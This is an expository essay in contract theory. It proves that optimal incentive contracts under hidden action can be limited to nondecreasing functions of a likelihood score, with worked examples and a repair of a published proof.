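# Why incentive contracts can be limited to nondecreasing functions of a likelihood score

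## The hidden-action problem and the claim to be proved

Moral hazard, or hidden action, arises when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), the action affects the outcome, and the principal can neither observe the action nor write it into a contract. For example, a manager runs a company for its shareholders, or a driver chooses how carefully to drive while an insurer covers the losses. The principal later sees data, such as profits or accident reports, that reflect both the agent's action and luck. An incentive contract, which both sides accept before the agent acts, specifies what the principal will pay the agent for every possible realization of the data.

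Such a rule could depend in any pattern on everything a firm records, such as monthly sales, customer complaints, the results of neighbouring branches and a supervisor's grade. However, under conditions specified in the model below, the principal loses nothing by reducing all the data to one number, a likelihood score, and paying a nondecreasing function of that number. Roughly, the score is the proportional change in the probability of the observed data when the agent raises his action slightly.

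The earliest models, from around 1970, treated the outcome as a function of the agent's action and a random state of nature. James Mirrlees dropped the state and let the agent choose directly among probability distributions over outcomes. According to Hart and Holmström (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, this change yields more economic insight. In *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 and published in 1999, Mirrlees also warned that the agent's first-order condition cannot always replace the requirement that the agent choose his best action. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström recognized the central term in Mirrlees's formula as the derivative of a log-likelihood and used it to determine which extra measurements can improve a contract. Steven Shavell independently proved part of the result about measurements.

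### The model

The principal offers a contract w(x), where x is all the data she will see, whether one number or many. The agent either accepts or goes elsewhere. If he accepts, he chooses an action a, usually called effort, and bears a private cost c(a). The data are then drawn at random with density f(x|a), which gives the relative probability of each x when the action is a. (If the data can take only finitely many values, f is an ordinary probability and integrals become sums.) The principal pays w(x), and the relationship ends.

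The agent's utility is u(w) − c(a), with u increasing and concave, so he prefers a sure payment to a gamble with the same average. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about average output minus average pay. Both know u, c and f.

Let a* be the intended action, the one that the contract is meant to make the agent choose, and let E[ · | a] stand for an average over the data when the action is a. The participation constraint,

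E[u(w(x)) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ Ū,

gives the agent at least the utility Ū available elsewhere. The incentive constraint,

E[u(w(x)) | a*] − c(a*) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) for every action a,

makes the intended action at least as good for him as any deviation. Limited liability,

w(x) ≥ w_min for every x,

puts a floor under pay, whatever the data show.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives three cases in which hidden action costs the principal nothing. In the first, the action determines output exactly, so she pays only for the right output. In the second, the agent is risk-neutral, so she can rent him the business for a fixed sum and he bears all the consequences of his effort, provided no floor on pay prevents this. In the third, some data are impossible under the intended action. For example, if output equals effort plus noise spread evenly between 0 and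 1, output below the intended effort a* proves that the agent slacked. She can set a severe penalty for such output, and an agent who takes the intended action will never incur it. The model excludes this third case by assuming that the same data are possible under every action.

The floor on pay also rules out rare but enormous penalties. Suppose that output is normally distributed around effort and that penalties have no limit. Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, sketches Mirrlees's proof that the principal can then pay a constant wage, impose an enormous penalty only after extremely low output, and come as close as she likes to the result she would get if she could observe effort. No contract is optimal in this case, because she can always do better by making the penalty rarer and harsher.

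### One action at a time

The principal has to choose both an action and a contract, and she can do this in two steps. Output depends on the contract only through the action, so fixing an action a* also fixes expected output. For each action she might want, the principal first finds the lowest expected pay, E[w(x) | a*], that the constraints allow. She then subtracts this minimum from the action's expected output and picks the action with the largest difference.

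*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a three-action example of this procedure, though with a risk-neutral agent. The actions yield expected rewards of 0, 4 and 6, and the smallest expected payments that get the agent to choose them are 0, 1 and 2.5. The principal would therefore keep 0, 3 or 3.5, so she induces the third and most demanding action even though it requires the largest payment.

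Finding the cheapest contract is also more tractable than choosing the action. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that the cost-minimization problem is a convex program when the agent's attitude to income risk does not depend on his action, as with u(w) − c(a). If the unknown is the utility from pay, v(x) = u(w(x)), the constraints are linear in v and the cost of delivering v is convex. The problem of choosing the action is generally not convex, but Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, remarks that most of the insights come from the cost-minimizing contract. From here on, a* is fixed.

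### Likelihood ratio, score and sufficient statistic

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one action divided by its probability under another. Authors differ on which action they put in the numerator. If the ratio is f(x|shirk)/f(x|work), a high value is evidence that the agent shirked.

When the action varies continuously, the relevant comparison is between a* and actions very close to it. The score is

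s(x) = f_a(x|a*) / f(x|a*),

where f_a is the derivative of f with respect to the action. It is also the derivative of log f(x|a) at a*. If s(x) = 0.05, raising the action by a small amount δ makes x more probable by about 5δ percent.

With only two actions the counterpart is

r(x) = 1 − f(x|shirk)/f(x|work).

The function r(x) is a score in the statistical sense. If the agent works with probability a and shirks otherwise, x has density a·f(x|work) + (1 − a)·f(x|shirk), and the score of this family at a = 1 is r(x).

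Suppose an agent can work at a cost of 1 or shirk at no cost, and the data consist of one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability under work | Probability under shirking | Likelihood ratio, shirk to work | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under work the average score is 0.1(−1) + 0.2(−1) + 0.3(1/3) + 0.4(1/2) = 0. The average of s(x) under the intended action is also zero, because s(x)f(x|a*) equals f_a(x|a*), and the integral of f_a is the derivative of the total probability, which is 1 at every action. More effort can make some data more probable only by making other data less probable. Under shirking, the average of r is −13/30, about −0.43.

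The zero mean gives the incentive constraint a simple reading. In the example, working has to raise the agent's expected utility from pay by at least the cost of effort:

−0.1·u(w_A) − 0.2·u(w_B) + 0.1·u(w_C) + 0.2·u(w_D) ≥ 1.

The left side is the average of u(w(x))·r(x) under work. Because r averages zero, it is also the covariance between the utility from pay and the score. Utility therefore affects incentives only through its covariance with the score, and an extra unit after every outcome has no effect. If the principal pays the same bonus after C and D only, it must be worth at least 10/3 units of utility. If she pays it only after D, it must be worth at least 5 units.

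A summary T(x) of the data is a sufficient statistic if, given T(x), the distribution of the data does not depend on the action. Equivalently, f(x|a) factors into g(T(x)|a)·h(x). In the example, merging A and B into one category gives a sufficient statistic because, given that one of them occurred, the chance that it was A is 1/3 whether the agent worked or shirked. The score also merges A and B, and with two actions it is always sufficient. With many actions, the score at a* may leave out information about actions far from a*.

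### What the principal already knows

In this model the principal can work out that the agent chooses a*, because she knows his utility, his cost of effort and the contract she offered. She therefore doesn't need the score to find out what he did. As Holmström puts it, "there is nothing to infer" when she sees the outcome.

The scores nonetheless rank the outcomes exactly as statistical inference would. An outsider who knows the table above but not the contract, and who initially thinks work and shirking equally likely, would put the probability of work at 1/3 after A or B, 3/5 after C and 2/3 after D. The principal, however, assigns probability 1 to work both before and after she sees the outcome. She ties pay to the score because the agent compares his expected pay under each action when deciding what to do.

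Once the agent has acted, variable pay only exposes him to risk, and both sides could gain by replacing it with a safe wage. But an agent who expected the safe wage would have no reason to work, so the principal must commit not to renegotiate, as Stole points out.

### The exact claim

The claim concerns the relaxed problem, in which a local incentive constraint replaces the global one. If a* is the best choice for the agent and lies inside the range of possible actions, the derivative of his expected utility with respect to the action must be zero there. Written with the score, this condition is

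E[u(w(x))·s(x) | a*] = c′(a*).

The relaxed problem is to minimize E[w(x) | a*] subject to this condition, the participation constraint and limited liability. The marginal cost of effort, c′(a*), is positive. In the two-action example, shirking is the only possible deviation, so the relaxed problem is the same as the original.

The claim is that for every contract that satisfies these constraints, some contract of the form w(x) = φ(s(x)), with φ nondecreasing, also satisfies them and costs the principal no more on average. So if the relaxed problem has an optimal contract, it has one that is a nondecreasing function of the score. The proof first averages out any variation in pay that does not depend on the score, then rearranges the remaining payments so that they never fall as the score rises.

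Such contracts suffice in the sense that the principal loses nothing by searching only among them. Not every nondecreasing function of the score is a good contract, and other optimal contracts may exist outside the class. *Midterm Review* (2026) makes an argument of the same type for a setting where pay lies between zero and a cap and higher output is always stronger evidence of work. For any contract that makes the agent work, there is one that pays the full cap above some level of output and nothing below it, still makes him work, and gives the principal the same expected payoff. She therefore has to choose only one number, the level of output at which the cap becomes payable.

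For a strictly risk-averse agent, the conclusion is often stronger. *Moral hazard with bounded payments* (Jewitt, Kadan and Swinkels, 2008) proves that an optimal contract exists and is unique under general upper and lower limits on pay. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (Azevedo and Wolff, 2025) uses a model with a wage floor like the one here. It shows that the relaxed problem has essentially one solution, in which pay is a nondecreasing function of λ + μ·s(x) for two constants λ and μ. In that setting, the conclusion applies to the optimal contract, not just to some optimal contract. Whether the solution also deters large deviations is a separate question. When it does, economists call the first-order approach (solving with the local constraint alone) valid.

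### Rising in the score, not in output

The claim does not require pay to rise with output. Stole gives an example with three levels of output, whose probabilities, from lowest to highest output, are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. The scores are −0.25, −3 and 0.8. The middle level is the strongest evidence of low effort, so the principal should pay least for it and somewhat more for the lowest. The same thing can happen when output is effort plus noise, if the noise density has two humps.

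The monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) removes the discrepancy. Under MLRP, higher outcomes are relatively more likely under higher actions, so the score is nondecreasing in the outcome. Pay that never falls as the score rises therefore never falls as output rises either. The table doesn't list the principal's earnings, but its four outcomes have this property if the principal earns least from A and most from D. If B were the most profitable outcome instead, its score would still be −1, and the principal would still have no reason to pay the agent more for B than for A.

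Dütting and colleagues count pay that falls as output rises among the shortcomings of optimal contracts and call it unnatural. Such pay also creates a practical problem when an agent can quietly discard output, because the agent would do so wherever pay falls. The principal may then have to require pay to rise with output. The model here omits that requirement.

A principal who relies on the claim can first compute the score from her measurements, then choose how pay should rise with it above the floor, and finally check that the agent would not prefer some action far from a*. If he would, she revises the contract. She can then compare the cost of inducing a* with and without a given measurement to decide whether that measurement is worth having.

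## Why the data can be reduced to the score

The first step of the proof takes any contract that satisfies the constraints of the relaxed problem and removes differences in pay among data with the same score. For each score, the principal averages the agent's utility from pay over all the data with that score, then pays the amount that gives him this average utility for certain.

### Averaging the agent's utility

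As before, v(x) = u(w(x)) is the agent's utility from pay. Let h be the inverse of u, so that h(v) is the payment that gives him utility v. Because u is increasing and concave, h is increasing and convex: each further unit of utility costs the principal at least as much as the one before. For each score s, define

v̂(s) = E[v(x) | s(x) = s, a*],

the average utility from pay among the data with that score, with each x weighted by its probability under the intended action. The new contract pays ŵ(x) = h(v̂(s(x))).

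The participation constraint still holds because averaging within groups does not change the overall average:

E[v̂(s(x)) | a*] = E[v(x) | a*].

The local incentive constraint still holds because all the data in a group have the same score. Multiplying by the score before or after averaging therefore gives the same result:

E[v̂(s(x))·s(x) | a*] = E[v(x)·s(x) | a*] = c′(a*).

The new contract also satisfies limited liability. If the old contract never paid less than w_min, the agent's utility from pay was never below u(w_min). Any average of these utilities is also at least u(w_min), so the new payment is at least w_min.

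That leaves the cost. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is no greater than the average of the function. Applied to h, it gives

h(v̂(s)) ≤ E[h(v(x)) | s(x) = s, a*] = E[w(x) | s(x) = s, a*].

The new payment at each score is therefore no greater than the average of the old payments at that score, so expected pay does not rise. It falls if the agent is strictly risk-averse and the old payments differed, with positive probability, among data with the same score. So for a strictly risk-averse agent, any optimal contract of the relaxed problem must depend only on the score, except perhaps on a set of data with probability zero.

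The old contract in effect contained a lottery, because pay could differ between data with the same score. Working slightly harder or less hard did not change the relative chances of those data, so the differences in pay gave the agent no local incentive. They did expose him to risk, for which the principal had to compensate him. The same reasoning rules out deliberate randomness, as Holmström concluded from his 1979 result ("pure randomization does not pay"). If the principal tosses a coin after seeing the data and lets it affect pay, the toss is one more piece of data that does not change the score, and averaging removes it.

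The argument for limited liability works only if the floor on pay is the same for all data with the same score. Averaging keeps pay within a fixed cap for the same reason. But Holmström also considers a cap that rises with output, because the principal can pay only out of her own wealth and what the agent produces. If two outcomes have the same score but different outputs, averaging could raise pay for the lower output above its cap.

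Stole proves a closely related result by a different method. He attaches a multiplier to each constraint and optimizes pay separately for each outcome. A measurement that does not affect the score does not appear in the resulting condition, so optimal pay does not depend on it. This proof is quicker, but it applies only to an optimal contract, whereas the averaging argument applies to any contract that meets the constraints and does not assume that an optimal one exists. The averaging argument does not show whether v̂(s) rises with s, which takes a separate argument.

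### The four-outcome example

We can now solve the example with outcomes A to D. Let u(w) = √w, so a payment of v² gives the agent utility v, and let his outside utility be 2. Pay cannot be negative. Working lowers the agent's utility by 1, so his average utility from pay when he works must be at least 3. The incentive constraint requires the covariance between his utility from pay and the score r to be at least 1.

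Expected pay is the average of v², which equals the square of the average of v plus the variance of v. Participation makes the first part at least 9. The incentive constraint puts a limit on the second part, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of r under work is 13/30, so the variance of v must be at least 30/13. Expected pay therefore cannot be lower than

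9 + 30/13 ≈ 11.308.

The contract v = 3 + (30/13)·r attains this minimum.

| Outcome | Probability under work | Score r | Utility from pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.479 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | 0.692 | 0.479 |
| C | 0.3 | 1/3 | 3.769 | 14.207 |
| D | 0.4 | 1/2 | 4.154 | 17.254 |

If the principal could observe effort, she would pay a flat 9. Because she cannot, she pays about 2.308 more on average, all of it to compensate the agent for risk.

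Outcomes A and B have the same score and get the same pay. Suppose the principal instead raises the agent's utility after A by 0.6, to 1.292, and cuts it after B by 0.3, to 0.392. If the agent works, A has probability 0.1 and B has probability 0.2, so the raise adds 0.06 to his expected utility and the cut subtracts 0.06. If he shirks, both probabilities double, so the raise adds 0.12 and the cut subtracts 0.12. His expected utility is unchanged in either case, so both constraints hold exactly as before.

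The principal now pays 1.670 after A and 0.154 after B, and her expected cost rises from 11.308 to 11.362. Averaging the agent's utility over the two outcomes reverses the change. The payments give the agent utilities of 1.292 after A and 0.392 after B. Given that A or B has occurred, the chance of A is 1/3, so the agent's average utility is one third of 1.292 plus two thirds of 0.392, or 0.692. A sure payment of 0.479 gives the agent the same utility and is lower than the uneven payments' average of 0.659.

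### Small and large deviations

Averaging over the score protects the local constraint, but it can change what the agent would get from an action far from a*. For a small change in action,

f(x|a) ≈ f(x|a*)·[1 + s(x)(a − a*)].

The probabilities of all data with the same score therefore change by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. An average that is correct at a* remains correct, to a first approximation, at nearby actions. The approximation fails farther away, where the probabilities of two outcomes with the same score may change by quite different factors.

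Suppose the agent in the example has a third action, cutting corners, with an effort cost of 0.3. Under this action the probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.25. Cutting corners makes B twice as likely as work does but leaves the probability of A unchanged, so A and B are no longer equivalent evidence. Under the uneven contract, which pays less for B than for A, cutting corners gives the agent 1.967 after the cost of effort and work gives him 2, so he works. After the principal averages A and B, cutting corners gives him 2.027, so he cuts corners. The averaged contract still deters shirking, but it would be cheaper for the principal only if the agent worked.

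A stronger version of the argument avoids this problem by averaging over a statistic T(x) that is sufficient for every action. Given T, the distribution of the data is the same whatever the agent does. The average utility v̂(T) = E[v(x) | T(x) = T] is therefore the same number at every action, and

E[v̂(T(x)) | a] = E[v(x) | a] for every a.

The new contract gives the agent the same expected utility as the old one from each action. If a* was his best choice before, it still is, so every global incentive constraint still holds. The arguments about limited liability and cost carry over with T in place of s. The proof doesn't use a first-order condition, so the action need not be a continuous variable.

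Holmström first gave the proof in this form. The principal sees output and an additional signal, output is sufficient for the pair, and Holmström averages the agent's utility over the signal at each level of output. Xie (2015), in *Information, Risk Sharing and Incentives in Agency Problems*, credits Frøystein Gjesdal and Grossman and Hart with the more general result. They compare two sets of measurements, where the principal could reproduce the distribution of one by adding noise to the other. For any contract based on the noisier measurements, they construct one based on the better measurements that is equivalent for the agent and at least as good for the principal.

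A statistic that is sufficient for every action supports a stronger conclusion than the score at a*, but it may reduce the data less, because it can consist of many numbers while the score is always one. Holmström noted in a footnote that a signal can leave the score unchanged at one action and still be informative at others. He called such cases exceptional and restricted his analysis to distributions for which the signal leaves the score unchanged at every action or at none.

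With two actions the gap closes. By the definition of r,

f(x|shirk) = (1 − r(x))·f(x|work).

The probability of x under either action is f(x|work) multiplied by a factor that depends only on r(x) and the action, so r is a sufficient statistic for the action. Averaging the agent's utility from pay over outcomes with the same r therefore preserves the agent's expected utility from both work and shirking.

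When the agent has more choices, the score at a* may also depend on data that the best contract should leave out. In *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) construct a case in which the principal wants the highest possible effort, effort has increasing returns, and the agent's only serious temptation is to make no effort. A signal can then change the score at the intended effort without helping to distinguish full effort from none. The cheapest contract does not use such a signal, even though small deviations from full effort would affect it.

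According to Azevedo and Wolff, under limited liability the local constraint generally suffices to deter large deviations as well, if the agent's outside utility is high enough.

### A published proof and its repair

The score version is Lemma 1 of *Optimal Monitoring Design* (Georgiadis and Szentes, 2020). In their model, the principal watches a quantity that moves randomly but drifts upward at a rate equal to the agent's effort. Watching is costly, and she chooses a rule for when to stop. Her data are the quantity's whole path up to that moment, so in principle pay could depend on every rise and fall.

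The score is the final position minus a* times the length of time the principal watched, so it measures how far the path ended above or below where the intended effort would have put it on average. Georgiadis and Szentes illustrate this with a path watched for a fixed time t. If the principal uses only the last reading, z, the score is z − a*t. If she also uses the reading at time t/2, the joint density changes but the score doesn't. By the lemma, for any stopping rule, pay in an optimal contract of the relaxed problem depends only on the score. Their relaxed problem has a wage floor, and its local constraint is an inequality, E[u(w)·s | a*] ≥ c′(a*). They leave out the participation constraint for simplicity and say all their results hold with it.

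The printed proof is in their *Supplement to "Optimal Monitoring Design"* (2020). It averages the wage at each score, where the proof above averages utility. The new contract thus has the same expected cost by construction, and it respects the floor. Since the agent dislikes risk, he gets at least as much utility from the average wage as he got on average from the separate wages:

u(E[w | s]) ≥ E[u(w) | s].

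The next step in Georgiadis and Szentes appears to fail as printed. They multiply both sides of the inequality by the score, take expectations and conclude that the agent's incentive is at least as strong as before. This works where the score is positive, because extra utility there rewards effort. But the score averages zero, so it must be negative for some data, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Extra utility at a negative score weakens the incentive. If pay varied only among paths with negative scores, averaging the wages would strictly weaken the agent's incentive, and a contract that only just satisfied the incentive constraint would then violate it.

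Replacing uneven payments with their average can remove the agent's incentive to work. In the four-outcome example, the uneven contract pays 1.670 after A and 0.154 after B, an average of 0.659. A flat payment of 0.659 after both outcomes gives the agent utility 0.812, up from an average of 0.692. But working instead of shirking now raises his expected utility from pay by only 0.964, down from 1. Since his disutility of work is 1, he shirks.

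Averaging utilities repairs the proof without any further assumption. The left side of the incentive constraint is unchanged, the floor still holds, and expected pay falls strictly if pay varied among paths with the same score. Pay in an optimal contract therefore cannot vary in this way, which is the lemma's conclusion. The participation constraint also still holds, because the agent's expected utility is the same. The supplement mixes contracts by utility a few pages later, in the proof that the optimal wage schedule is unique.

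The model also makes the difference between local and global sufficiency concrete. If the agent chooses effort a rather than a*, the probability of a given path is multiplied by

exp[(a − a*)·s − ½(a − a*)²·τ],

where s is the score and τ is the time at which the principal stopped. If she always watches for the same length of time, the score is sufficient for every level of effort. If her stopping time depends on what she has seen, two paths with the same score can differ in length. The term with τ contains the square of the deviation, so it is negligible when the deviation is small and can matter when it is large. Georgiadis and Szentes deal with this by giving separate conditions under which the solution of the relaxed problem also solves the original one.

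### Separating money from effort

The proof relies on the form u(w) − c(a), in which the agent's attitude to a gamble over pay is the same whether he works or shirks. Without this, random pay could itself provide an incentive. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral when he works but risk-averse when he shirks. The principal could add a zero-mean lottery to his pay, which would make shirking less attractive without changing her expected payment or his expected utility from working. Averaging out the lottery would remove this added incentive to work.

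A less artificial case is one where effort costs the agent money, so that his utility is u(w − c(a)). At any given wage, an agent who shirks is then richer than one who works. If people tolerate risk better as they get richer, as economists usually assume, the shirker minds a lottery over pay less than the worker does. Replacing the lottery with a sure payment that the worker finds equally good therefore makes shirking no more attractive. This means that averaging over a sufficient statistic doesn't make any action that costs less than a* more attractive. If tolerance for risk fell with wealth, the shirker would mind the lottery more than the worker does, and the principal might want to keep some noise in the contract.

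Grossman and Hart allow a more general form,

G(a) + K(a)·V(w), with K(a) > 0,

where V is the utility of money and G and K describe how effort affects the agent. Chaigneau and colleagues note that an agent has such a utility function if and only if his preferences over income lotteries do not depend on his effort. The form u(w) − c(a) is the case in which K is constant. Another case is an agent with exponential utility, −exp[−ρ(w − c(a))], whose effort costs money. His utility equals exp[ρc(a)] multiplied by −exp(−ρw), so K(a) = exp[ρc(a)] and G(a) = 0.

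The principal now averages V(w) in place of u(w). His expected utility from action a is G(a) + K(a)·E[V(w) | a], so averaging over a sufficient statistic still leaves it unchanged at every action. The local constraint has one more term than before:

G′(a*) + K′(a*)·E[V(w) | a*] + K(a*)·E[V(w)·s | a*] = 0.

Because of the middle term, raising V by the same amount after every outcome can change the agent's incentive, which it could not do with u(w) − c(a). Averaging V over outcomes with the same score still works, because it preserves both the average of V and the average of V times the score.

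### Risk-averse principals and risk-neutral agents

A principal who cares only about average pay has no reason to distinguish between outcomes with the same score. *Information space conditions for the first-order approach in agency problems* (Jung and Kim, 2015) starts from the observation that, with such a principal, the contract from the first-order approach depends on the signals only through the likelihood ratio. A risk-averse principal also wants to share the risk in output with the agent.

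Suppose A and B still have the same score but the principal earns more from B. She would rather pay the agent a little less after A, when she is poorer, and a little more after B. Her optimal contract in Holmström's model does this, so pay depends on output as well as on the score. Xie gives the example of a lawyer in a medical malpractice case, whose fee usually depends on both the hours worked and the result. Xie proves that a strictly risk-averse principal always gains by adding output to the contract, unless the other data already reveal it. This is true even if output carries no information about the agent's action, because basing pay on output lets the principal share risk with the agent.

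The averaging argument still works for a risk-averse principal if she averages only among data with the same score and the same output. The constraints on the agent hold as before, and Jensen's inequality applies twice. Average pay falls or stays the same at each output, and what the principal keeps no longer varies at random once output and the score are known, so she benefits from both. Holmström's proof similarly holds output fixed and averages only over the additional signal. A risk-averse principal can therefore reduce her data to two numbers, output and the score. Xie also considers cases where she cannot write output into the contract, such as when she has to pay before she learns it. She may then want pay to depend on measurements that help predict output, even if they add nothing about effort.

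For a risk-neutral agent, utility is proportional to money, h is a straight line, and Jensen's inequality becomes an equality. Basing pay only on the score then leaves the principal's expected cost unchanged instead of lowering it. If the agent in the example had utility u(w) = w, the principal could raise his pay after A by 0.6 and cut it after B by 0.3, provided the floor allowed the cut, and her expected cost would stay the same. An optimal contract may therefore pay different amounts for outcomes with the same score, although the principal can always find one that depends only on the score.

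## Why pay should not fall as the score rises

After averaging, pay depends only on the score, but it may still fall at some points as the score rises. The principal could, for instance, pay more for weak evidence of effort than for strong evidence. One way to prove that she gains nothing by this is to solve for the cheapest contract and show that its payments rise with the score. Another is to take any contract whose payments are out of order, put them in order, and check that the principal pays no more.

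### Solving for the cheapest contract

Let v(s) be the agent's utility from pay at score s, and h(v) the payment that gives him utility v. The principal minimizes E[h(v(s))] subject to participation, the local incentive constraint and the floor on pay. To solve this, put a price on each of the first two constraints: λ on a unit of expected utility and μ on a unit of incentive, E[v(s)·s]. Apart from constants, the principal then minimizes

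E[h(v(s)) − (λ + μ·s)·v(s)].

Nothing in this expression links pay at one score to pay at another, so she can choose v(s) separately at each score, subject only to the floor. Economists call this pointwise minimization. Since h is convex, the best v(s) is the one at which h′(v) = λ + μ·s, or the floor if h′ is already higher there. If an extra dollar adds u′(w) to the agent's utility, an extra unit of utility costs 1/u′(w) dollars, so h′(v) = 1/u′(w). The cheapest contract therefore satisfies

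1/u′(w(s)) = λ + μ·s

wherever it pays more than the floor. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, call this the Mirrlees–Holmström condition, in a version that also allows for a risk-averse principal.

The left side rises with pay, because a risk-averse agent values an extra dollar less as he gets richer. On the right, λ is the rate at which the lowest expected pay rises with the agent's outside utility Ū, and μ is the rate at which it rises with the required incentive c′(a*). In the four-outcome example h(v) = v², so the condition is 2v = λ + μ·r. Matching this to the cheapest contract, v = 3 + (30/13)·r, gives λ = 6 and μ = 60/13, or about 4.615. Raising Ū by 0.01 would add about 0.06 to expected pay. Raising the agent's cost of effort by 0.01 would add about 0.106, because it would tighten both constraints.

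Holmström interprets the size of the score as a ratio of benefit to cost. Changing pay after data x affects the agent's incentive in proportion to |f_a(x|a*)|, the rate at which effort changes the probability of x. The cost of exposing him to risk is proportional to f(x|a*), which is how often he faces the changed payment. Pay should therefore depart most from a flat wage where |f_a(x|a*)| is large relative to f(x|a*).

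To confirm that this contract is the cheapest, suppose that some λ ≥ 0 and μ give a contract v* that meets all the constraints, with λ = 0 if the agent gets more than he needs to participate. Let v be any other contract that meets them. Since v* minimizes the expression above at every score,

E[h(v)] ≥ E[h(v*)] + λ·(E[v] − E[v*]) + μ·(E[v·s] − E[v*·s]).

The last term is zero because both contracts provide the incentive c′(a*). The term with λ cannot be negative because either λ is zero, or v* gives the agent only the minimum and v gives him at least as much. So v costs at least as much as v*.

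The floor is a separate constraint for every possible x. This makes the usual Lagrangian methods awkward, as Kadan and Swinkels point out in a 2006 draft of *Moral hazard with bounded payments*, which they later published with Jewitt. Minimizing only over utilities at or above the floor avoids this difficulty and leaves two numbers to find, λ and μ. Azevedo and Wolff first fix λ and raise μ from zero. At μ = 0 pay is flat and the agent has no incentive to work. The incentive grows continuously with μ until it reaches c′(a*). They then choose λ so that the agent participates.

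The incentive can grow enough only if the range of utilities the principal can offer, multiplied by the average of max(s, 0), exceeds c′(a*). In the example, this average is 0.3 and the required incentive is 1, so the range must exceed 10/3. With u(w) = √w and no cap on pay, the range is unlimited.

### Why μ is positive

If μ were negative, the same condition would make pay fall as the score rises. The local incentive constraint rules this out. Because the score averages zero, the constraint requires

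Cov(v(s), s) = E[v(s)·s] = c′(a*) > 0.

If μ = 0, the agent gets the same utility at every score and the covariance is zero. If μ < 0, his utility never rises with the score. Let v(0) be his utility under the condition at a score of zero. Then v(s) − v(0) is at most zero at positive scores and at least zero at negative scores, so [v(s) − v(0)]·s is never positive. Because the score averages zero, the average of this product equals the covariance, E[v(s)·s], which therefore cannot be positive. Both cases contradict the constraint, so μ must be positive. Azevedo and Wolff prove the sign in essentially this way.

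Holmström's original proof is longer, partly because it covers a risk-averse principal. To share risk, such a principal might let the agent's pay rise with output even if μ were zero. This would give the agent some incentive to work, so the covariance alone would not determine the sign of μ.

Holmström compares the optimal contract with the one that shares risk best, which has the same λ but μ = 0. Suppose μ were zero or negative. The principal would then keep at least as much as under pure risk sharing where the score is positive, and at most as much where it is negative, so she would gain at least as much from more effort. Under pure risk sharing she does gain from more effort, because her share rises with output, so her marginal gain under the optimal contract would also be positive. But if she has chosen a* optimally, that gain plus μ times the second derivative of the agent's expected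 utility with respect to effort must equal zero. The second derivative is negative at the agent's best choice, so μ would have to be positive, which contradicts the assumption. Holmström concludes that the principal would like the agent to work harder than he does.

Holmström's proof assumes that a* is the agent's best choice, which the relaxed problem does not guarantee. Economists often use rising pay to show that a* is his best choice, and their argument would be circular if it relied on this proof to show that pay rises. The covariance argument needs only the local constraint, and it applies to any a*, even one the principal would not choose. Kadan and Swinkels avoid the circularity with another method, which they credit to Rogerson's *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* (1985). They require the incentive to be at least c′(a*) instead of exactly c′(a*), and the multiplier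 on such an inequality cannot be negative.

### Putting the payments in order

The other proof does without multipliers. Suppose two scores, s₁ < s₂, each have probability p under the intended action, and the contract gives the agent more utility at the lower score: v₁ at s₁ and v₂ < v₁ at s₂. The principal can swap the two payments. If the agent chooses a*, he faces exactly the same chances of each payment as before, so expected pay, his expected utility and the highest and lowest payments all stay the same. His incentive rises by

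p·(v₁ − v₂)·(s₂ − s₁) > 0.

The principal can also reorder all the payments at once, matching them to scores from lowest to highest. If the score has a continuous distribution, let G(s) be the probability under a* of a score no higher than s, and let Q(q) be the q-quantile of the agent's utility under the old contract. The new contract gives the agent utility ṽ(s) = Q(G(s)). For example, the median score earns the median utility.

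The Hardy–Littlewood inequality implies that this reordering cannot reduce E[v·s]. One way to see this is from a standard formula for covariance:

Cov(v, s) = ∬ [P(v > y and s > z) − P(v > y)·P(s > z)] dy dz.

Reordering the payments changes neither P(v > y) nor P(s > z), where v is utility and s is the score. The probability that both events occur is at most the smaller of these two probabilities. When utility never falls as the score rises, the joint probability equals the smaller one for every y and z, so no other assignment of the same payments gives a larger covariance between v and s.

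If the incentive now exceeds c′(a*), the principal can weaken it and save money. Let m be the agent's average utility from pay, and replace ṽ(s) by

m + θ·(ṽ(s) − m), where θ = c′(a*)/E[ṽ(s)·s].

Since θ lies between 0 and 1, this moves every utility toward the average, which stays at m. The incentive falls to c′(a*), and the payments keep their order. Each new utility lies between its old value and m, so the payments still satisfy any fixed floor or cap. Because h is convex, expected pay cannot rise, and it falls if the agent is strictly risk-averse and the original incentive exceeded c′(a*).

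When a score has positive probability, as in the four-outcome example, reordering may assign several different payments to it. The principal can then replace them with a single payment that gives the agent their average utility, as in the first step of the proof. This average does not fall as the score rises, because no utility at a lower score exceeds any utility at a higher one.

Suppose the agent's utility from pay in the example is 0.642 after A and B, 4.219 after C and 3.854 after D. This utility averages 3 and its covariance with the score is 1, so the contract meets the same two constraints as the cheapest one. But it pays more for C than for D, although D has the higher score, and it costs 11.405 on average instead of 11.308.

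When the agent works, C has probability 0.3 and D has probability 0.4. The highest utility, 4.219, now goes to D, but it covers only 0.3 of D's 0.4 probability. The agent therefore always gets 3.854 when C occurs, but gets 4.219 three quarters of the time when D occurs and 3.854 otherwise, for an average of 4.128 under D.

| Contract | Utility after A or B | Utility after C | Utility after D | Incentive | Expected pay |
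|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.642 | 4.219 | 3.854 | 1.000 | 11.405 |
| Payments reordered | 0.642 | 3.854 | 4.219 or 3.854 | 1.018 | 11.405 |
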